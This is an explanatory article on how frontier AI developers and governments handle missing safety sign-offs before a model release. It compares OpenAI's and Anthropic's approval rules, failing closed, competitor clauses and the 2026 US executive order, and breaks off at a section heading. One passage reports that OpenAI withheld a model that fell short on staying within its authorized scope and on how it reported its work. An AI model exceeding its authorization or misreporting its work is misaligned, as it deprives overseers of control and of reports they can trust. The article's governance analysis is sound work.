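# Release decisions for frontier AI models when a required safety sign-off is late or unavailable

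## What a safety sign-off is and the ways it can be missing

A safety sign-off is a recorded statement by a named person or body that an AI model meets a safety condition for its release. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, may need several sign-offs before a launch, from groups inside the company and sometimes from outside evaluators or a government testing body. The approver is the person or body whose sign-off the rules require. A release gate is a point in the release process that a model may not pass until stated conditions hold, and the sign-off is the evidence that they do. A problem arises when a required sign-off has not arrived by the planned release date.

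### What a release involves

"Release" covers several events. Employees usually get a new model first. A small group of vetted customers or testers may then try it in a limited preview. The public gets access after that, through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small vetted group and admits wider groups later.

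Each of these steps can require its own safety review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computing environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. The company's written policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also covers agents that only employees use, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. It also covers significant changes to the terms on which an existing model is available, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its weights, so a model can need a second review even if it hasn't changed.

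A model can be delayed at different gates, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had holds at two. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on both. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while testing continued. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the six-week delay applies to the early training of Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January, although CyberScoop's headline ties it to the release.

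The open-weights gate needs special care because a developer can't withdraw a model that others have copied, as it could one running only on its own servers. A refusal to sign off is therefore of little use if it arrives after the weights are released. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when he postponed an open model in July 2025, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* reported.

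### Frameworks, thresholds and residual risk

Many of the conditions at a gate come from the developer's safety framework, a published policy that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards and decisions the company requires. METR, an AI evaluation organization, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began to publish such policies that September. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve. By its count, nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and Magic's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's do not. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. OpenAI (2026) has since issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework, based on its Preparedness Framework, to match its practices to Californian and European requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety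 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way, so anyone applying the 2025 wording should first check whether it is still in force.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before anyone outside the company gets access. A model reaches a Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards must then also be in place during development, regardless of release plans.

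Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment as well as measurement. At OpenAI, automated tests come first, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper study with outside experts or laboratory work. Nobody knows at the outset whether the panel will ask for more study, which is one legitimate reason for a sign-off to run late. The answer can also stay uncertain. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days, so a release schedule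 set in July could not have allowed for it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that developers can never reduce the risks to precisely zero, though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. So a sign-off does not certify that a model is harmless. Under OpenAI's rules, a Safeguards Report sets out how a given deployment could lead to severe harm, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and where the evidence is thin. Somebody with authority then accepts the remaining risk or declines to. The sign-off can therefore be missing even when every test result is available, because nobody has yet accepted the risk.

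### Advice, consent and notice

People use "approval" to mean advice, binding consent or notification. An advisory review produces advice for whoever decides on the release. If the review is binding, the release may not go ahead without the reviewer's consent. Notification means telling someone who need not answer.

OpenAI's framework includes all of these. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee makes the go or no-go decision, and a committee of the board has visibility into the process. Even the company's own summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the language of approval for the group's recommendations, which it describes as "ranging from approving deployment to requesting further evaluation", before adding that leadership takes the final decision. A product manager who hears that the safety group has "approved" the model could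 reasonably think it is cleared for release when leadership has not yet decided.

Silence has a different effect in each case. If advice is missing, the decision-maker can still decide, but with less information. If binding consent is missing, nobody else can authorize the release unless the rules provide a substitute. If the recipient of a notice doesn't respond, the developer has usually met its obligation by sending it, though some rules give the recipient time to object. The categories also overlap. OpenAI keeps a committee of its board informed, but the board may also reverse a decision, so if the board is silent, a release decision stands but could still be reversed later.

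### Four states of a missing sign-off

A sign-off is late when the approver is working on it but has not answered by the agreed date. It is incomplete when the approver has answered only in part, lacks some of the evidence, or has asked for more tests. The approver has refused when they have reviewed the evidence and found that the model does not meet the condition. The approver is unreachable when nobody can ask them because they are ill, traveling or out of contact. In all four cases, the launch team sees the same blank signature line.

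OpenAI's procedure separates some of these states. The advisory group may recommend deployment, request further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient. The review is still incomplete if the group requests further evaluation, but a finding of insufficiency is a no, though it is not binding because the group is only advisory.

OpenAI's delay of its open model in July 2025 is a fair example of an incomplete review. Altman said the company needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that he did not yet know how long this would take. OpenAI had already postponed the model once, a month earlier. The stated reason, according to Silicon UK, was unfinished work, and nobody announced a finding against the model.

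GPT-6.1 Astra, a later OpenAI model, is a different case. The company chose not to release it in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization, or on how it reported its work to the user, which is an adverse finding. Yet Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, covered the same decision for the Associated Press as a delay, and by November OpenAI itself was writing of holding back such models "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". The case shows how soon a failure to meet a standard can be described as a need for more time, but it does not document a refused signature, because neither news report mentions a formal sign-off.

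Inside a company, mistaking a refusal for a late or unavailable sign-off can do real damage because each needs a different response. A late reviewer needs a reminder, more help or a new date. If the approver is unreachable, the company can use a deputy, a person named in advance who may sign when the approver cannot. If the launch team applies either remedy to a refusal, the model can end up approved without having changed. The deputy may sign what the approver declined to sign, or a deadline may pass as though the reviewer had not already answered.

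If a report is late, waiting will probably produce it, but waiting does not resolve a refusal. A model that exceeds its instructions will keep doing so unless somebody retrains it or restricts what it can reach. After a refusal, the developer should ask again with a different model, better safeguards or a smaller release. OpenAI's advisory group is supposed to point to such options when it finds the safeguards insufficient. The alternative is an override, in which someone with higher authority decides to release without, or against, a required sign-off. An override may be a bad decision, but it is visible and somebody can answer for it. If a company records a refusal as a delay and releases on the new date, it has overridden the approver without anyone admitting it.

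An incomplete review can be hard to tell apart from a refusal, because a reviewer who dislikes what they see may find it easier to request another test than to write "no". Asking the approver what would change their answer helps. The review is incomplete if they name a result that has not come in yet, but they have refused if they name a change to the model or its safeguards, even if they never wrote "no".

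### What happens if nobody answers

A hold is a decision to postpone a release while an approval or a fix is outstanding, whereas a default is what happens if nobody decides. A company fails closed if its standing rule is that a release does not happen without explicit approval. It fails open if the release goes ahead unless someone stops it. Deemed approval is a rule that treats an approver's silence past a deadline as consent. Its immediate effect is much the same as failing open, but the record then contains an approval that nobody gave.

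The written argument for failing closed goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for securing shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credited the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser had made ten years earlier. Under this principle, access should depend on permission rather than the absence of a prohibition. A user starts with no access, and the designer states the conditions for granting it.

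They gave two reasons. First, the designers of any large system will think too little about some of the objects in it, and a default of no access protects those objects. Second, mistakes come to light sooner when access must be granted. A fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains, while a fault in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let in someone who should stay out, and possibly nobody notices.

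The same reasoning applies fairly directly to a model release. Suppose a reviewer's email goes to a spam folder. A company that fails closed launches only with approval, so a lost approval stops the launch, and the product team calls within the hour. A company that fails open launches unless someone objects, so if the lost email is an objection, the model goes out anyway. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes a term close to "sign-off". A "prescript" is a rule that a person must follow before getting access, and it is meant to make room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

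The analogy is limited. A user who cannot open a file loses a few minutes, whereas Amodei, in the passage that CyberScoop quotes, calls Anthropic's holds "costly delays". Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They explain which mistakes each default tends to hide, but the right default for a given gate also depends on other factors, above all how much harm a wrong release would do and whether the developer could undo it.

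### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model to the public on Tuesday. Its internal safety group has recommended the release. An outside biology evaluator is judging whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the evaluator's report is four days late. A government testing body is still within its agreed window for testing the model. The executive who signs for the release is on a long flight.

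No one has refused to sign off. The company has the internal group's recommendation, but it is only advisory. The biology report is late, and the company does not know what is in it. It may be a refusal, and an evaluator who has found something worrying has good reason to take longer to write it up. The government testers are not late, because they still have time left, and whether the company must wait for them depends on whether their review is binding. The executive is unreachable until the plane lands. A deputy could sign in the executive's place on Tuesday morning, but without the biology report.

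## Whose approval binds inside the company

Whether the developer in the invented example may launch on Tuesday depends first on its own rules, and the public part of those rules is usually its safety framework. Anyone planning the launch can ask, for each body in that framework, whether the model can ship if that body doesn't respond. Frameworks rarely specify this. OpenAI's does for its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic's comes close in one situation. For the other bodies, readers have to infer the answer from the wording.

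### How to read a framework for the effect of silence

The verb a framework uses for each body is the first clue to whether that body's approval is binding. A body that "approves" or "makes the final decision" can normally stop a release, but one that "recommends", "reviews" or "oversees" cannot do so on the strength of that word alone. The framework may also specify what happens if the body does not act. Some rules allow others to proceed without it, while others require "explicit" approval, so silence does not count as consent. If a framework has neither provision, the natural inference is that the release must wait because nobody has approved it, but a launch team with a deadline may infer the opposite.

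A condition on release is separate from a required signature. The rule "No model with this capability ships without sufficient safeguards" applies no matter who signs, so an executive who may act without a reviewer still may not ship without the safeguards. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and if the reviewer is absent, the executive makes that judgment.

It also matters who can change the rule, because a rule that binds the chief executive is weaker if the chief executive can rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside trust. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a launch manager with a copy a few months old could easily have the wrong one. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether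 to adopt a change and the company's leadership decides, as it does with a release.

Some of the rules may not be public. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, saying that the company's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see". Staff may therefore need an approval that the published framework does not mention.

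### OpenAI's decision procedure

OpenAI's procedure is in Appendix B of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It may be unclear whether a smaller update is covered, and in ambiguous cases the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. The group also approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, but it only advises on whether to release a model.

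The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group can still answer when its members disagree, and presumably when some are absent. Appendix B does not specify a quorum, a deadline or a stand-in for the chair. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair, and appoints the members for one-year terms, so the group's members depend on the people they advise for their seats.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Under the company's written rules, leadership can release a model even if the Safety Advisory Group never gives its advice. The group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot block a decision by delaying.

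This clause is defensible because an advisory group that could stop a release by never finishing its review would have a veto without having to give a reason. The clause leaves the decision with a person who has to answer for it. The drawback is that the group cannot make leadership wait. If the group asks for three more weeks for a laboratory study, leadership may agree or refuse.

The clause lets leadership proceed without the group, but the automated evaluations are still required, as are the safeguards for a model at the High threshold. In practice, the executive who decides on the launch would then also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but Appendix B does not require leadership to record that it went ahead without the group.

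The default is stricter at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's table of thresholds calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework rewrite that Constantin had reported two weeks earlier was apparently still to come. The announcement has its own section on the safeguards such capabilities require, so the framework alone doesn't set out everything that binds a Critical model.

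After leadership decides, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. Appendix B does not require leadership to wait for the committee or the board, and it sets no deadline for the board to use its power to reverse a decision. These powers are weak protection if leadership decides to publish weights.

Appendix B also has a fast track for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance because staff have learned something new about a model's safety. Staff can then ask the group to process a report urgently, though OpenAI doesn't define "urgently" in hours or days, and the chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate reaction. An approaching launch date doesn't qualify, so a launch team can't use the fast track just to hurry an approval. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, according to its *An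 Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), and that beta version already gave the group the job of maintaining a fast track for emergencies.

Outside evaluators have no veto under the framework either. If OpenAI judges that a deployment needs deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which becomes part of the evidence. More recently, the company gave four organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) what it calls deep access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine and states that reports will follow, but mentions no power to hold a release.

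Under these rules, the late biology report in the invented example would not stop the launch by itself. Someone designated by the chief executive could approve the launch on Tuesday morning if they could honestly conclude, without the report, that the safeguards were sufficient. They could not honestly conclude that if the report was meant to establish it.

### OpenAI's documents of 2026

When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework sets a much lower threshold for serious risk, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A release could therefore need an assessment under the newer framework even if it raises no concerns under the older one.

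Under the main rule in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations that sufficiently reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved", but that sentence does not name the approver. The company documents why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". The framework refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework on who decides. That appendix covers the chief executive's role and includes the clause on filibusters.

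The one new body is the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's most capable general-purpose models in the European Union. The board oversees systemic risk there. The framework neither requires the board's consent for a European launch nor rules out such a requirement, so a launch manager in Dublin would need an answer from the company's lawyers before the release date.

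OpenAI's statement of November 2026 requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. But OpenAI writes only that the resulting determinations may go to the Safety Advisory Group, with the Safety and Security Committee overseeing them. The two texts are compatible if a review must take place but the group does not have to do it. On that reading, OpenAI could launch a model after someone else reviewed it, but launching with no review would break the rule. OpenAI could settle the point by stating who may complete the review if the group does not.

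### Anthropic: two signatures, sometimes four

Anthropic's approvals are harder to tie to a launch date, because most of them apply to a document that is not published with each model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all models public on a given date, and some that only employees use, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts write it and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then give it final review and approval. They ultimately decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what deployment or development plans, if any, follow from it.

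A model launched between two reports is still subject to checks. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed in public, the company must also publish an analysis of it at deployment. For a model that only employees use, the analysis may follow up to 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has analyzed before. The policy does not name an approver for these analyses or define "relevant", although it makes the officer responsible for interpreting the policy. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment, so employees' access has its own procedure.

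If the Responsible Scaling Officer does not respond, the sensible reading of Anthropic's policy is that a launch requiring the officer's approval waits. Nothing in the policy lets the chief executive approve alone or treats the officer's silence as consent after a deadline, and it has no equivalent of OpenAI's clause on filibusters. But the policy provides no deputy for the officer, whereas OpenAI allows a designate for an unreachable chief executive. It also has no tie-break if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The public text does not specify what happens if the officer is unreachable.

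The two executives normally approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board. They then promptly share the report, their decisions and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors. This only notifies the two bodies, so the decision stands if neither responds.

Anthropic may argue that a model's risks are tolerable partly because other developers' models impose similar risks anyway, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Silence from the trust therefore does not count as approval. This is the clearest case of failing closed in either company's approval procedure.

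It is less clear when the two extra approvals are needed. Anthropic must add an analysis of its competitors to the report if it finds the industry-wide risk high and rests its case even "partly" on marginal risk, but it needs the extra approvals only if that argument plays a major role. The policy does not specify who decides between "partly" and "major". The two executives who would otherwise have the final word are best placed to decide, and they have some reason to prefer "partly". Because a Risk Report mostly covers models that are already public, the board or the trust could also withhold approval of a report on a model that customers are using, and the policy does not specify what would then happen to the model.

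### When the external review is unfinished

Anthropic also commits to completing an outside review, with at least one reviewer, of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk, and it counts as such if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that it is. The trust can also ask for a review in other cases. It gained this power in April, along with the right to approve the choice of reviewer, according to the policy's history page (Anthropic, 2026).

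An unfinished external review does not currently prevent the board and the trust from acting, and nothing in the policy makes a release wait for it. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments may therefore arrive about five weeks after the board and the trust have the report, even if everyone is on time. Anthropic says that it will try to work toward finishing the external review before the board and the trust finish theirs, and that it may require this later. Anthropic must still obtain the review if it is late, but does not say what it would do if a reviewer never delivered one.

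A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for the company to observe or expect a doubling of the rate of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing of 10 November 2026 that it had determined the threshold to be met. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states with some uncertainty that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold.

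Zinner points out that both documents can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the duty to get an external review depends on a model crossing the threshold. Anthropic could apparently declare the threshold met and publish a heavily redacted report without having to get an external review, as long as no individual model in the report had crossed it. The trust could still get a review by asking for one.

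### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each have their own framework with conditions for halting a deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A halting condition specifies when to stop, but not who may declare that the condition has been met or what staff should do if that person doesn't respond.

Developers borrow from one another's frameworks. In footnotes to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track, and notes that its own two kinds of report parallel Anthropic's. Developers have borrowed much less on who decides, as the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic shows, so a third company may not have a clause on filibusters or require a second signature. Staff at the other four companies need to check the current version of their own framework for answers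 to the questions about verbs, absences, deadlines and deputies, and get a written answer to any question it doesn't cover.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how a rival's conduct may affect their own precautions. A competitor's launch can change the standard that the approver applies, but it does not supply a missing sign-off or biology evaluator's report.

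OpenAI's clause lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must assess that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The clause requires no extra signature, so the chief executive or a designate makes this decision too.

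Competitors also factor into OpenAI's procedure at an earlier, less conspicuous point, when the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. One of the group's listed considerations is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The framework does not require public acknowledgment at that step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary recommendation without anyone invoking the formal clause.

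Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, with version 3.0. The previous policy committed the company to mitigations that would bring its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An appendix to the policy lists commitments for particular competitive scenarios, but Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario has arisen. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

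Under the older policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer who wanted to refuse a release could cite a required safeguard that was not in place. Now the officer and the chief executive weigh risks against benefits, so the officer has more discretion but less to cite when a colleague asks why the launch is late. Missing a goal in the company's published safety roadmap does not by itself require a refusal either, because Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments.

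The objection to competitor clauses is that they let a company weaken its safeguards when competitive pressure is greatest, and that the same company judges whether they apply. Suppose one careless developer releases a model with a dangerous cyber capability and weak safeguards. A more careful developer can argue that its own release, with somewhat better safeguards, adds little to the existing risk. Later developers can argue the same. Each may be right about its own contribution while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would keep its safeguards above the careless developer's level, but it could still lower them most of the way to that level.

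Public criticism of the two companies has been broader than this. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement on Anthropic's risk-taking that had gathered more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety publishes the newsletter and led the statement, so this is not a neutral account. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Neither criticism proves that a competitor clause has lowered a safeguard, but if the attorney general is right, the people who would apply OpenAI's clause should not be trusted with it.

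Anthropic replies that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It argues in its policy that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Amodei made a version of this argument in his November essay, which is quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, though he does want the industry to slow down. OpenAI claims that a global standard would help to solve such collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

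The reply is a good argument against a long pause by one company but a weaker one for relaxing a particular safeguard, because a developer that lowers its protections toward those of the least careful developers is letting them determine how careful it is. Anthropic's own conduct suggests there is some room to wait. It delayed training its next model by six weeks, though no incident forced it to. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that this is a substantial delay in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A sign-off that is four days late would delay a release far less, and a developer that cites competition as its reason for not waiting should have to explain why.

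When OpenAI relies on a competitor's conduct, it must acknowledge this publicly, while Anthropic needs two more approvals, from its board and its trust, neither of which its chief executive controls alone. Anthropic's requirement is the stronger protection when an approver doesn't respond, because either body can stop the report by not answering. However, the requirement applies only if somebody first admits that the argument from competitors played a major role.

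### The approvers compared

The OpenAI entries come from the Preparedness Framework, except the one on the Irish board, which comes from the Frontier Governance Framework. The Anthropic entries come from version 3.4 of that company's policy. "Inferred" marks an effect that the wording implies but the company does not state.

| Body | Advisory or binding | Stated deadline | Stated deputy | Effect of silence |
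|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group, on a release | Advisory | Not stated; "urgently" on the fast track | Not stated; the chair decides for the group | Leadership may decide without it |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group, on whether the framework covers a model in an ambiguous case | Binding | Not stated | Not stated; the chair decides for the group | Not stated for this case; leadership's general power to decide without the group may apply |
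| OpenAI: chief executive | Binding | Not stated | A person whom the chief executive designates | No release (inferred) |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Oversight; can review decisions | Not stated | Not stated | Decision stands (inferred) |
| OpenAI: board | Can reverse a decision | Not stated | Not stated | Decision stands (inferred) |
| OpenAI: board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Oversight for EU purposes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
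| OpenAI: outside evaluators and experts | Advisory | Not stated | Not stated | Release can proceed (inferred) |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Binding on Risk Reports and "relevant" deployment decisions | Not stated | Not stated | No approval (inferred) |
| Anthropic: chief executive | Binding on Risk Reports, jointly with the officer | Not stated | Not stated | No approval (inferred) |
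| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in the ordinary case | Notified after approval | Not stated | Not stated | Decision stands (inferred) |
| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Binding; both must approve explicitly | Not stated | Not stated | Report stays unapproved; effect on a model already public not stated |
| Anthropic: external reviewer | Advisory | 30 days from receipt, as a request | Not stated | Board and trust can act without the review (inferred) |

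## What governments require before release, and what their silence means

In the invented example, a government testing body still has time left in its agreed window on launch day, but in most places no law makes the developer wait for it. At the end of 2026, the main regimes for frontier models require developers to disclose information or invite them to offer access, and leave the release decision to the company. An authority's silence therefore does not usually block a launch. It does not clear the model either, because the authority can still intervene later, even if its consent was never required. The United States is the hardest test of this claim. Its federal process is voluntary on paper, but the government forced two models offline in June 2026.

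### The June 2026 executive order

The federal process is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It concerns "covered frontier models", a label that depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop the classified tests used to make that decision. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only mediocre hacking ability would fall outside the order.

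Under the voluntary framework that the order calls for, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no deadline for the government to tell a developer whether its model is covered.

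The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. Some accounts don't make this distinction. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the window as 30 days before the public gets the model. In a staged release, a developer that offers the government the full 30 days and then gives partners a three-week preview needs a testable model 51 days before the public launch, rather than 30.

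Nothing happens under the order when the period ends. The government does not have to reach a verdict, and it shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could hand over a model for a month and hear nothing. The order does not let the government extend the period, and the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer that wants an answer has little leverage, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

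The length of the window was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that developers consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. This is sensible because a company that has planned for the window can still decline to use it, without having to choose between a late launch and an awkward refusal.

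The arrangement also includes a framework that agencies had until 1 August to design. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the deadline but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. The administration showed it to more than ten companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, according to 高, so the framework may not have been final. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

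A day earlier, 28 organizations across the political spectrum had asked Trump to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some portions may need to stay confidential but argue that the public should know the standards and the structure of the process. They also worry that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They have a good case, and the secrecy also creates a practical problem for a launch team. A participating company may have agreed to terms that do not appear in the order, such as terms on extensions or on what it will do if the government has not finished. The company's lawyers need to check the confidential document before anyone concludes that silence has no effect.

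高 writes that two people at the August meeting told reporters that administration advisers would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models. This reported exemption is a serious gap because a developer cannot take back an open-weight release.

### Why a voluntary process can be hard to refuse

Lawyers and analysts doubted from the start that companies could freely decline to participate. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. According to 高, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system" and thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model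 is a national security risk.

Events in June support her view. The Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offline, and later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Neither step depended on the new framework, which did not exist yet. The licensing disclaimer restricts only how officials may read one section of the executive order and does not affect the government's other legal powers.

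These episodes narrow the claim that silence leaves the decision with the developer, but they don't refute it. Anthropic had to comply with an explicit order, so its case did not involve silence. OpenAI's case is more difficult. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the administration as "delaying then approving" GPT-5.6. If officials have asked a company to wait for their approval, and the company believes they could impose an export control if it went ahead, their silence works much like a refusal, whatever the order's wording. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a proposed licensing system as formalizing the administration's current approach.

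A developer should therefore find out whether any official has asked it to hold the model. If so, it should get the request in writing, along with the legal basis and the name of the person who can lift the hold. That name may be hard to get. In August the White House had still not put one department or official in charge of dealing with companies on AI oversight, according to 高, and the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were sharing the lead. If nobody has asked for a hold, waiting is the company's own choice, even if it tells its staff or customers it is "waiting for the government." It may be a very good choice, particularly if the testers are looking at a capability that the company's own staff cannot assess.

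### The federal testing center

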